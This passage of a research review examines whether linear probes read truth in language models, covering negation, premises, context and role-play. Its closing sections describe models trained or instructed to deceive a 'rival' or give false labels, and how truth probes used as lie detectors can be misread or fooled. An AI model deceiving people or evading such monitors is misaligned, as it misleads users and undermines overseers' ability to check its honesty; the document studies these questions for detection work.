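For a small example, let t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), and set the topic average to zero.

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
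|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A difference-in-means probe trained on the two affirmative statements points along (1, 2). It classifies both of them correctly but gets both negated statements wrong, even though the first number alone gives the truth of all four. If the training set contains as many negated statements as affirmative ones, the second numbers cancel out in the averages and the probe points along (1, 0).

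The example also suggests why adding negated statements to the training data helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. They added 550 negated statements about companies to roughly 16,000 affirmative ones. In the example, if a share q of the training statements is negated, the probe points along (1, 2 − 4q) and gives "Paris is not in Japan" a score of 8q − 3, which is positive only if more than 37.5% of the training statements are negated. Their neural-network probes could in principle have made better use of a few negated examples, so this can only be part of the explanation.

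A linear probe can classify sentences both with and without "not" correctly only if the model has already combined the "not" with the rest of the sentence. Suppose the model represented only two separate things, whether the city and country belong together (c = 1 or 0) and whether the sentence contains "not" (n = 1 or 0). A linear probe would compute a·c + b·n + k and call a statement true if the result was positive. The true statements are those with c = 1, n = 0 or c = 0, n = 1, so the probe would need a + k > 0 and b + k > 0, which add up to a + b + 2k > 0. The false statements are those with c = 0, n = 0 or c = 1, n = 1, so it would also need k < 0 and a + b + k < 0, which add up to a + b + 2k < 0. These two sums contradict each other, so no weights can classify all four statements correctly.

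Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in versions of Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. Their classifier, which uses these directions, distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. It also detected 95% of lies in more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the effect in one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by writing each fact in the four forms of the table above. The truth direction t_A is the average activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and t_N is the same difference for negated statements. t_G is proportional to t_A + t_N, and t_P to t_A − t_N. On facts left out of training, t_A had an AUROC of 0.98 for affirmative statements but 0.08 for negated ones, where it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The general direction,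 t_G, scored 0.95 on the negated statements.

The cosine between t_A and t_N measures how much negation changes the truth direction. It would be 1 if one direction served both kinds of sentence equally well, and −1 if the model represented only whether the sentence would be true without "not". It is −0.6 in the worked example, and Vicidomini measured −0.415. The negative value means that the association-like part was larger than the general part in the model Vicidomini tested, though the general part was large enough for a probe to read accurately.

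It is less certain that t_G is a single feature. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether it might combine several features, which could make a probe fail on other kinds of text. Bürger agreed that he couldn't rule this out. He said the direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and different final punctuation, but needed many more such tests.

### Larger models and deeper layers

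Bao and colleagues suspected that whether a probe works on negated sentences depends more on the model than on the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics (animal classes, cities, chemical symbols, scientific facts, inventors and Spanish translations) and tested them on negations of the same statements. The control with random weights had already shown that such probes can't create a truth direction in an untrained model.

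The probes worked better on more capable models. They succeeded on none of the six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions. In the stronger models, the choice of probe made almost no difference, which supports Bao and colleagues' view that the problem lies mainly in the model.

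However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above chance (0.5) as a success, which is lenient. In the two-direction account, a probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. If the two vectors are at right angles, the probe gives a true negated statement a score of |t_G|² − |t_P|² and a false one the negative of that. Since real activations are noisy, the AUROC rises above 0.5 gradually once t_G becomes longer than t_P. A success by this standard therefore means that the probe's scores depend more on truth than on association, perhaps only slightly more.

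This makes their disagreement with Bürger and colleagues smaller than it looks. Bao and colleagues didn't use the two-direction classifier, partly because they expect the affirmative and general truth directions to converge as models improve. On the two-direction account, this would mean that t_P shrinks relative to t_G. They can't tell from the models they tested whether capability is the cause, since the two generations of Llama also differ in their training data.

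The balance between t_G and t_P also changes across the layers of a single model. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on their negations. In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every negated statement as if the "not" were absent. From the middle layers on, the probes classified negated statements well. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and after that t_G accounted for more than t_P.

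Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing. The early layers almost perfectly match the predictions of an associative representation, but the later layers don't, so a conclusion about the model can depend on which layer a researcher reads. Bao and colleagues read the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 and 13, about where the two directions have equal weight, and might have had more success at deeper layers. But depth can't explain every failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann read three of the last nine layers of LLaMA 30b and still found below-chance accuracy.

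### Fine-tuning can turn the probe the right way round

Training after the main stage of text prediction also affects how a model represents negation. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared models before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues. The prompt asked whether a statement was true. Laubrock trained probes on simple statements about cities, applied them to negated ones, and scored the model's own answers.

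The table gives d′ for two open models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. This measure is 0 at chance and negative when false statements score higher than true ones. Its maximum here is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, before fine-tuning | Probe, after | Answers, before | Answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | −1.28 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Apertus | −1.43 | 3.05 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

Before fine-tuning, the probes in both models tracked whether the city and country matched, regardless of the negation. After fine-tuning, their outputs had the right sign. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B already answered the negated questions perfectly, so they didn't need this training.

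Another of Laubrock's probes identified the truth of negated statements perfectly in every base model. This is weaker evidence than it seems for Laubrock's conclusion that these models had already combined the fact with the negation. If every statement in a set is negated, a probe can be right every time by detecting whether the city and country belong together and reversing the sign, even if the model ignores "not". To show that the model accounts for "not", a probe has to work on both affirmative and negated statements with the same sign.

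To find where the improvement arises, Laubrock also copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations of the statement's own tokens at layer 12 reproduced 82% of the improvement in the answers. It reproduced 75% even when the statement came before the question, so its activations couldn't depend on the question. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated sentence. In Apertus, the same procedure reproduced at most 23% of the improvement, and most of the change was in the tokens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. Two models can therefore both answer correctly even if only one has changed much in how it represents the sentence.

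### "And", "or" and counting

Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". With Llama-3.1-8B, all the probes succeeded on both, where success again means an AUROC above 0.5. The probes did noticeably better with "and" than with "or" on animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" statements may be harder for the model to interpret.

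Neither success requires any logic. Suppose a true part adds 1 to the score and a false part subtracts 1, whatever word joins them.

| Parts | Total | With "and" | With "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2 | true | true |
| One true | 0 | false | true |
| Both false | −2 | false | false |

Every true conjunction scores higher than every false one, and the same is true of disjunctions. The AUROC is therefore 1 on each set, although the score does not depend on whether a statement uses "and" or "or".

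A probe might detect whether anything in the sentence is false. This shortcut would explain why disjunctions were harder, which simple addition doesn't. The probe would get every conjunction right, but it would give a disjunction with one true part the same low score as one with none. Suppose both parts are true in a quarter of the true disjunctions. The probe would score those above the false disjunctions and score the rest the same as the false ones, giving an AUROC of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, which Bao and colleagues would count as a success.

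The way to exclude both shortcuts is to keep the parts and change the connective. "Paris is in France or Tokyo is in Korea" should score high and the version with "and" should score low. If the scores are probabilities, there is an exact rule:

P(A and B) + P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

For example, if the parts score 0.9 and 0.2 and the conjunction scores 0.15, the disjunction should score 0.95. The conjunction should never score higher than either part, and the disjunction should never score lower. A probe can have a high AUROC and still break these rules, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores within a set.

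Counting statements are harder for a probe to classify by just adding up how true each part is. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. With two cities in the list, the statement is much like a conjunction, and probes trained on single facts classified it well, as they did ordinary conjunctions. With longer lists, a third German city makes the statement false. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, barely above chance, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82.

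This is what we would expect if the probes were adding up matches between cities and countries. But they may instead fail because the model uses another direction to represent the results of counting, as the 0.82 suggests. Similarly, probes trained on one-step sums did much worse on two-step ones. Poulis and colleagues also acknowledge that the longer statements differ in more than their logic. So these results are good evidence against a single truth direction for every kind of statement, but weaker evidence that the model can't evaluate these statements.

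### A direct test of coherence

Mendozza and Søgaard (*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, 2026) applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards to decoder-only models, which predict each token from the ones before it. They trained linear probes on the models' main activations and on individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Large models did well on accuracy. Probes trained on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires.

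Coherence was weaker, and Mendozza and Søgaard describe it as moderate across models. They measured it by calibrating the probes, so that their scores could serve as probabilities, and by testing them on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. Calibration matters because the scores of a statement and its negation should sum to one. For example, a probe could give true affirmative statements 0.95 and false ones 0.05, but give true negated statements 0.4 and false ones 0.1. It would rank every true statement above every false one within each set, yet "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan" would get 0.05 and 0.4, which sum to only 0.45.

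Coherence might fall short partly because models may not represent falsity as the opposite of truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate classifiers for "is true" and "is false" on 16 models and compared their directions. If truth and falsity were opposites, the cosine between the directions would be about −1. It was less negative for every type of probe, and least negative for the type that generalised best. A low truth score therefore does not quite mean that the model represents the statement as false, and a model might reject a statement without accepting its negation to the same degree.

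Mendozza and Søgaard also found that pushing activations along the probe directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which meets the standard of use. They think their results, especially those for individual heads, support the view that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts. The steering result is evidence that the directions matter to the model, but it can't separate truth from association by itself. In the worked example, pushing along (1, 2) changes both numbers, and either could cause a change in an answer. A more specific test would push along t_G alone and check whether the model becomes more likely to accept negated statements as well as affirmative ones.

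### Could an association pass?

The three associative explanations of negation in people, inhibition, opposites and stored units, predict different probe results. Inhibition is the easiest to exclude. If "not" only weakened the link between "Paris" and "France", a probe trained on affirmative statements would separate negated statements less sharply, but it would still score the false ones higher than the true ones. Its AUROC on negated statements could rise towards 0.5 but not above it. The results for Apertus after fine-tuning and for the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are therefore good evidence against inhibition. Barely passing Bao and colleagues' threshold is not good evidence, because noise could lift an inhibited signal to just above 0.5.

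Activating an opposite is a poor explanation for statements about cities, since "in France" has no single opposite. It is a better explanation for "The shop is not open", because the opposite of "open" is "closed". Animal classes fall in between, because "fish" has only a few common alternatives. Comparing a probe's results on cities and on animal classes would therefore help test this explanation.

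A model is also unlikely to have seen a whole sentence like "The city of Krasnodar is not in Japan" often enough to memorise it as a unit. It could still treat "is not in" as a unit meaning something like "is outside". To rule this out, researchers could train a probe on sentences with "not" and test it on less common forms of negation, such as "It is false that Krasnodar is in Japan", or on invented places that the prompt describes.

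A fourth possibility, which is harder to rule out, is that the model has learned to reverse the score whenever a sentence contains "not", without representing what the "not" applies to. This would give the right answer for every simple negation in these experiments. It would give the wrong answer for "Paris, which is not in Spain, is in France", which is true. It would also fail on "It is not the case that Paris is not in France" if the model reversed the score only once. A propositional representation should handle both sentences, because its "not" applies to a particular part of the sentence.

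As with implicit attitudes, passing all these tests would show more about how a model processes a sentence than about what it has stored. Its weights might still hold only an association between Paris and France.

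## Does stating a premise change how true the model represents its conclusion?

To test the effect of evidence, researchers keep the sentence that a probe scores the same and change the text before it, whereas adding "not" changes the sentence itself. Schouten and colleagues ran the most direct test on four open models: Llama 2 7B and 13B, and OLMo 7B before and after instruction tuning.

### Five versions of a premise

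Schouten and colleagues took their sentences from two existing datasets. In SNLI, the premise describes a picture and the conclusion is another claim about the same picture. The model isn't given the picture, so the premise is almost its only evidence about the conclusion. EntailmentBank consists of school science questions, each with a few facts that together entail the right answer. They paired the same facts with a wrong answer to create contradictions. For these questions, the model may already have learned the answer, and may also have learned that the premises are true.

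Each prompt gives the premise and says whether it is correct, then gives the conclusion. For a question about the main function of a tree's trunk, where the right answer is "support", one of the premises had these versions:

| Premise | Example |
|---|---|
| Affirmed | "Providing support is a kind of function" is correct |
| Negated | "Providing support is a kind of function" is incorrect |
| Unrelated | "Role means function" is correct |
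| Scrambled | "Oyniagdvm esmktbg qo i idpv eg ptmxrqog" is correct |
| Absent | (only the question and the answer) |

The prompt ends by calling the conclusion either "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe reads the activations at that last word. If x⁺ and x⁻ are the activations for the two endings, the conclusion's score is

p(h) = ½ (1 + p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)).

For example, if the "correct" ending scores 0.9 and the "incorrect" ending 0.3, the conclusion scores 0.8. A premise that raises both endings' scores by the same amount doesn't change the conclusion's score.

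Schouten and colleagues trained probes using logistic regression, difference in means, contrast-consistent search and a new variant of contrast-consistent search. They trained each kind of probe once on conclusions without premises and once on conclusions with affirmed premises, then tested both probes on all five versions.

### The error scores

Let p(h; q⁺) be the conclusion's score after an affirmed premise and p(h; q⁻) its score after a negated one. The premise effect is

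PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h).

The premise effect should be positive if the premise entails the conclusion and negative if the premise contradicts it. One error score, SV, adds up the effects that have the wrong sign. The other four error scores measure consistency and don't depend on the labels. They are all expressed as multiples of the premise effect, so researchers can compare probes that react strongly with probes that react weakly. Below, q̃ is a scrambled premise and q′ is an unrelated one.

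| Error | Formula | Zero if |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | \|p(h; q̃) − p(h)\| / \|PE\| | scrambled text has no effect |
| E2 | \|p(h; q′) − p(h)\| / \|PE\| | an unrelated premise has no effect |
| E3 | max{(p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, 0} | a negated premise never has the same kind of effect as an affirmed one |
| E4 | \|p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)\| / \|PE\| | a negated premise has exactly the same effect as an affirmed one |

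E3 and E4 correspond to two reasonable ways of reading a text. Suppose a prompt says that "Fog is made of water droplets" is incorrect. E3 corresponds to a reader who trusts the prompt and so loses a reason to think that droplets in fog scatter light. A reader who already knows what fog is made of will ignore the denial and reason from the fact, as in E4.

No model can score zero on both E3 and E4. Let r = (p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, so that r is 1 if the negated premise has the full effect of the affirmed one and 0 if it has none. Then E3 = max(r, 0) and E4 = |r − 1|. E3 is zero only if r is 0 or less, and E4 is zero only if r is 1. Their sum is 1 when r is between 0 and 1, and more than 1 otherwise. A negative r can still be sensible, because denying a reason for a conclusion may count against the conclusion. An r above 1 isn't sensible on either reading, since it means the premise has more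 effect when negated than when affirmed.

### What the scores did

The table gives average scores for Llama 2 7B and logistic regression, at the layer where each probe was most accurate.

| Dataset and training | Entailed, affirmed | Entailed, negated | No premise | Contradicted, negated | Contradicted, affirmed | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
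| EntailmentBank, with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| SNLI, without premises | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| SNLI, with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

In the first row, the probe was trained without premises. Even so, affirmed premises correctly raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.78 for entailed conclusions and lowered it to 0.24 for contradicted ones. But unrelated premises moved the scores 0.90 times as far as relevant ones, and scrambled premises moved them slightly further than relevant ones. E1 and E2 measure only the size of a change, so they don't show whether irrelevant text consistently raises or lowers scores.

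The rise from 0.50 to 0.78 may also overstate the effect of the premises. Schouten and colleagues give a single no-premise average for all conclusions. In EntailmentBank, the entailed conclusions are the right answers, which the model may represent as more true even without a premise. Suppose right answers score 0.65 without a premise and wrong ones 0.35, which averages 0.50. If adding any text doubled the probe's raw output (the input to σ), the scores would become 0.78 and 0.22, close to the observed result, even though the content of the premise had no effect.

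Amplification by any added text can't fully explain the result, because negated premises contain nearly the same words but left the averages at only 0.59 and 0.41. Measuring how much it contributes would require premises that entail false conclusions as well as true ones. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses this kind of design, with plausible and implausible examples of both valid and invalid arguments. Its measure of the "content effect" is 1 if a model's judgements of validity depend only on plausibility and 0 if they are independent of it.

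Training the probe with premises improved the results. The average scores moved out to 0.92 for entailed conclusions and 0.10 for contradicted ones, and E1 and E2 fell to 0.52 and 0.58. The training data now contained the differences that premises make, so the probe could learn a direction that reflects them. However, E1 and E2 are ratios, and they also fall when the premise effect grows. Taking half the gap between entailed and contradicted conclusions as a rough measure of the premise effect gives 0.27 for the first probe and 0.41 for the second. Unrelated premises then moved the scores by about 0.24 for both probes (0.90 × 0.27 and 0.58 × 0.41), and scrambled ones by 0.28 and 0.21. The second probe was much more sensitive to relevant premises but hardly less sensitive to unrelated ones.

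The larger Llama 2 model was not consistently better. On EntailmentBank, its most accurate logistic regression probe trained without premises had an E1 of 1.80. In Llama 2 7B and OLMo, Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was accurate but unaffected by premises. If these models contain a separate estimate of how likely a conclusion is on its own, the probes did not detect it.

### Denying the premise

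On EntailmentBank, a model may ignore the word "incorrect" because it relies on its own knowledge that the premise is true, or because it associates the premise's words with the answer. Both explanations predict a high score. SNLI separates them because the model has no knowledge of the picture. If the model relies on its own knowledge rather than the prompt, the premise should have little effect.

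SNLI premises had a large effect on scores whether the prompt affirmed or denied them. With the probe trained on premises, entailed conclusions averaged 0.90 after an affirmed premise and 0.81 after a denied one. Denying a premise moved scores in the same direction as affirming it, and about four-fifths as far (E3 = 0.79). The probe trained without premises scored entailed conclusions slightly higher after a denial (0.71) than after an affirmation (0.67).

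As in the example of the customers and the open shop, it is incoherent for a conclusion's score to rise after both a premise and its denial. We would expect this pattern if the score reflected an association between the premise and the conclusion.

A denied premise can still be some evidence for the conclusion. If someone describes a picture as a man playing the guitar, the picture probably has more to do with guitars than most do, even if the description is wrong. But this could hardly explain why denying a premise has almost as much effect as affirming it. Another possible explanation is a known flaw in SNLI, that the wording of a conclusion often reveals its label. One probe trained without premises reached 63% accuracy while barely reacting to premises. Extra text of any kind might amplify such cues, but scrambled premises moved the scores less than denied ones did (0.57 against 0.79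 for the probe trained with premises), so the content of the denied premise must have contributed.

The failure also appears in the models' own outputs, so the probe is not its only cause. Schouten and colleagues scored entailed SNLI conclusions by comparing the probabilities that Llama 2 7B gave to the words "correct" and "incorrect". The scores averaged 0.57 after an affirmed premise and 0.58 after a denied one, compared with 0.65 and 0.64 for the 13B model. These models date from 2023 and had no instruction tuning. In OLMo, instruction tuning made the later layers much more sensitive to whether the prompt affirmed or denied an EntailmentBank premise, so the failure may be less common in models trained to follow instructions.

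### Changing the premise without changing the words

Changing a premise's text also changes which words the model reads, so word association could always explain a change in the conclusion's score. Schouten and colleagues avoided this in another experiment by changing the activations and leaving the text alone. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, they moved the vectors for the word "correct" after each EntailmentBank premise, and for the full stop after it, along a truth direction towards "false". The distance was the gap between the average true and average false statement. They then scored the conclusion along the same direction.

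Entailed conclusions became less true by this measure, and contradicted conclusions became more true. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points for entailed conclusions. Directions from logistic regression had less effect than those from difference in means, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. For comparison, in the same model, replacing "correct" with "incorrect" in the text lowered the average for entailed conclusions by 15 points when the difference-in-means probe was trained without premises, and by 28 points when it was trained with them.

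This is better evidence of inference than any of the averages. The words were identical, so their associations with the conclusion can't explain the change. The conclusion's score also didn't just follow the premise's, since that would have moved entailed and contradicted conclusions in the same direction. Schouten and colleagues conclude that the truth direction is one of the causes through which a premise affects a conclusion. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't establish that the model used the logical relation between the two. In EntailmentBank, every entailed conclusion is also a right answer. If a seemingly false sentence made the model less confident about every statement, the scores of right answers would also fall and those of wrong answers would rise.

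If earlier sentences affect the score of a conclusion, scores might also change gradually as a model reasons step by step. Baram Sosis looked for this in *measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought*, using Qwen1.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Writing out the steps raised the largest model's accuracy on simple arithmetic questions from 49% to 81%. But linear probes trained to predict which of three answers the model would give did little better than chance until the model had calculated the result. This is only weak evidence against updating, because an intermediate step such as 50 + 10 = 60 doesn't favour any of the three options unless the model also works out the remaining steps in advance. Sosis notes that larger models, or models trained to reason, might behave differently.

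### Context rotates the truth vector

All these comparisons use the same probe for prompts with and without a premise, which assumes that the model represents truth along the same direction in both. Bao and colleagues applied probes trained on plain facts to answers based on a passage, where an answer may be faithful to the passage but false because the passage is false. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma measured how much the truth direction changes when context is added.

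They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. The statements came from fact-checking sites, film plots, legal texts and ConflictQA, a dataset with passages written to support or contradict what a model has stored. For each statement, they told the model to support it or to refute it, and recorded the activations just before it answered. The truth vector v is the activation before the true answer minus the activation before the false one. With v_c for the vector with context and v_n for the vector without, they computed

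θ = arccos( v_c · v_n / (|v_c| |v_n|) ) and m = |v_c|² / |v_n|².

The angle θ measures how far context rotates the vector, and m is above 1 if context moves the true and false answers further apart.

The two vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers and was smallest near layer 15 in the two larger models, but it never reached zero. After that, it stayed level for most datasets. Context usually increased the separation, though less consistently in the last layer. In that layer, m was 1.34 with supporting passages and 1.20 with contradicting ones for Llama, and 1.02 and 0.98 for Mistral.

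Rotation would help explain why Schouten and colleagues got a larger premise effect from probes trained with premises. A probe fitted along v_n measures only the part of v_c that lies along v_n. If context lengthened the vector by 16% (which makes m about 1.34) but also turned it by 60 degrees, the probe would measure a separation of 1.16 × cos 60° = 0.58, little more than half the original, even though the model now separates the answers more clearly. Conversation can have an even greater effect. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a few exchanges could reverse a truth direction.

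Passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge rotated the vector more than passages that supported it. In Llama's last layer, contradicting passages rotated it 13 to 22 degrees more than five kinds of random text, from strings of letters to passages about other questions. Supporting passages rotated it between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more than random text. This fits a model that has more to revise when a passage contradicts it, but it also fits an associative system, which would react more to a passage that conflicts with its learned links.

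θ and m also can't show that a passage made the model represent a statement as more or less true. If we swapped the labels "true" and "false" for a statement, v_c and v_n would both change sign, but θ and m would stay the same. They therefore measure how context alters the contrast between supporting and refuting a statement, whichever of the two is correct. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma found no consistent correlation between either measure and changes in the probabilities of the words "True" and "False".

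### Why would irrelevant text matter?

Some of the premises that Schouten and colleagues call unrelated are relevant to the conclusion. In EntailmentBank, the unrelated premises are distractors on the same topic. For example, one question asks which parts of the water cycle form sinkholes, and the right answer includes infiltration. One "unrelated" premise is that infiltration can follow runoff in the water cycle, which gives some support to that answer. In SNLI, the unrelated premise describes a different picture, but the prompt presents it as a correct description of the current one. If the picture shows identically dressed children outside a building, it is unlikely to show men eating in a restaurant, so the score for the restaurant conclusion should fall. E2 would count that drop as an error. Scrambled text is the fairer control, and it still moved the scores by 0.5 to 1.0 times the premise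 effect.

Ravfogel and colleagues offer one explanation of why text can affect the truth score of a statement it has nothing to do with. Their small model learned to keep track of how truthful the text had been so far, because this helped it predict what came next. Its training text consisted of pairs of facts that were either both right, with probability ρ, or both random. With many possible answers, knowing which kind of pair it is dealing with saves the model

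H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits in predicting the second fact. That is 1 bit if half the pairs are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The mechanism compares the model's memory with the text. When the model reads "The capital of France is", it retrieves "Paris". If the next word is "Paris", the retrieved and observed answers cancel out and leave a shorter vector than if the next word were "Rome". The network then rescales all vectors to a standard length, which enlarges whatever else a short vector contains, including the prediction for the next fact. The model is therefore more confident in its stored answer for the next fact after a true statement than after a false one.

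Their evidence that true and false statements cluster in real text is weak. In a set of 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked about 2% of events as certainly false, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But the annotators were marking whether an article presents an event as having happened, so the resignation in "The minister did not resign" would count as a false event even if the article were accurate.

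The evidence from larger models is better. Llama-3-8B assigned 4.55 times less probability to the correct completion of a simple fact after two false sentences than after true ones. Moving its activations towards "true" restored some of that probability. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe on a statement predicted whether the preceding sentences were true, with an AUROC that rose from below 0.5 to 0.83 during training. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that rescaling produces the truth direction in Pythia, and they present their mechanism as one of several possibilities.

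If the model tracks how truthful the text is overall, that would explain many of the EntailmentBank results without any inference from premise to conclusion. The unrelated premises are true and the prompt labels them correct, so they should make the model more confident in right answers and less confident in wrong ones. Labelling a true premise incorrect should have the opposite effect, as should moving the premise's activations towards "false". Schouten and colleagues observed this pattern.

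The other results are harder to explain as effects of how truthful the premises make the text seem. Scrambled text is neither true nor false, but it moved scores about as much as true, unrelated sentences did. A prompt that calls gibberish correct might make the text seem unreliable. Gibberish should then lower the scores of right answers while unrelated facts raise them, but E1 and E2 ignore direction, so they can't test this. SNLI is a bigger problem because the model can't know whether a description of an unseen picture is true, so such descriptions should reveal little about how truthful the text is. Yet when the probe had trained without premises, scrambled and unrelated premises had about as much effect as relevant ones.

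Irrelevant text also changes what models answer. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) showed 21 models 100 statements before asking whether a true statement was correct. When the 100 statements were about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk, the models frequently withdrew more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. Familiar fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, generally caused fewer withdrawals. If only the truth of the surrounding text mattered, we might expect familiar fiction to cause at least as many, unless the models treat it as true within its story. Answering "neither true nor false" also counted as a withdrawal, so some withdrawals may have occurred because models took the whole prompt to be about an imaginary world. These are changes in answers, and probe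 scores or stated probabilities might behave differently.

Schouten and colleagues already have most of the material for a decisive test, because they also made prompts that label the unrelated and scrambled premises incorrect. If the model only tracks how truthful the text is, labelling an unrelated fact incorrect should lower the scores of right answers, and moving that fact's activations towards "false" should lower them as much as the same change to a relevant premise. If the model uses the logical connection between premise and conclusion, only changes to the relevant premise should affect the scores.

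## Conversations, role-play and instructions that reverse the probe

A premise can give a model a reason to represent a conclusion as more or less true, but a request to play a character or give wrong answers does not. If a probe's score changes after such a request, the model may represent the claim's truth differently, it may be representing what the character believes, or the probe may never have measured truth. Some role-play experiments have found that probe scores reverse completely and others that they barely change, partly because researchers trained their probes in different ways.

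### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They used yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with "yes" the right answer to half of them. They put each possible answer in the assistant's turn, recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No", and trained a logistic regression probe to separate right answers from wrong ones.

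Let φ(q, a) be the probe's raw output for answer a to question q, with a⁺ the right answer and a⁻ the wrong one. The factuality margin is

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)].

If "No" gets 3 and "Yes" gets −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5. A negative margin means the probe scores wrong answers above right ones overall. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out. So does a leaning towards "yes", because it raises the margin on half the questions and lowers it on the other half.

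Lampinen and colleagues then told the model that it was opposite day and added two examples, including the claim that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin became negative. Because the facts hadn't changed, the researchers suspected that the probe had tracked which answer the model should give. The training data contained only ordinary chats, where that answer is also the true one.

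### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Jayabahu (2026) calls this problem perfect aliasing and studies it with a simple game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. It answers with a letter, and the code linking letters to bits changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by reading the letter.

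Training a probe on allies alone causes the same problem as training it on affirmative sentences alone. The true bit and the prescribed answer always match, so the probe may track either. If it tracks the prescribed answer, it misclassifies every rival trial. Training on rivals alone doesn't help, because the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposites in those trials.

Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model with rewards until it deceived the rival on every trial tested. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The first probe also detected the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.994, because reversing the labels turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x.

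The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have found a copy of the bit stated in the prompt. To test for copying, Jayabahu made the model work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A mixed-trial probe on a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which counts against simple copying. The information may still have little effect on the answer. In the reward-trained model, pushing activations along the mixed-trial direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

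Retraining a probe for every prompt can also produce an apparent reversal. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. On rival trials, probes retrained for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. In one version, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. The model and prompt were the same, so the apparent reversal came from the choice of probe.

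The same ambiguity affects an earlier study, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025), in which models had to label statements "True" or "False" after a prompt that told them to be honest, to be deceptive, or neither. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 97% of the time with the honest prompt and 10% with the deceptive one. Probes on the activations just before the answer could predict the required label in all three conditions. Long and colleagues conclude that the model preserves the facts and that its later layers change the answer.

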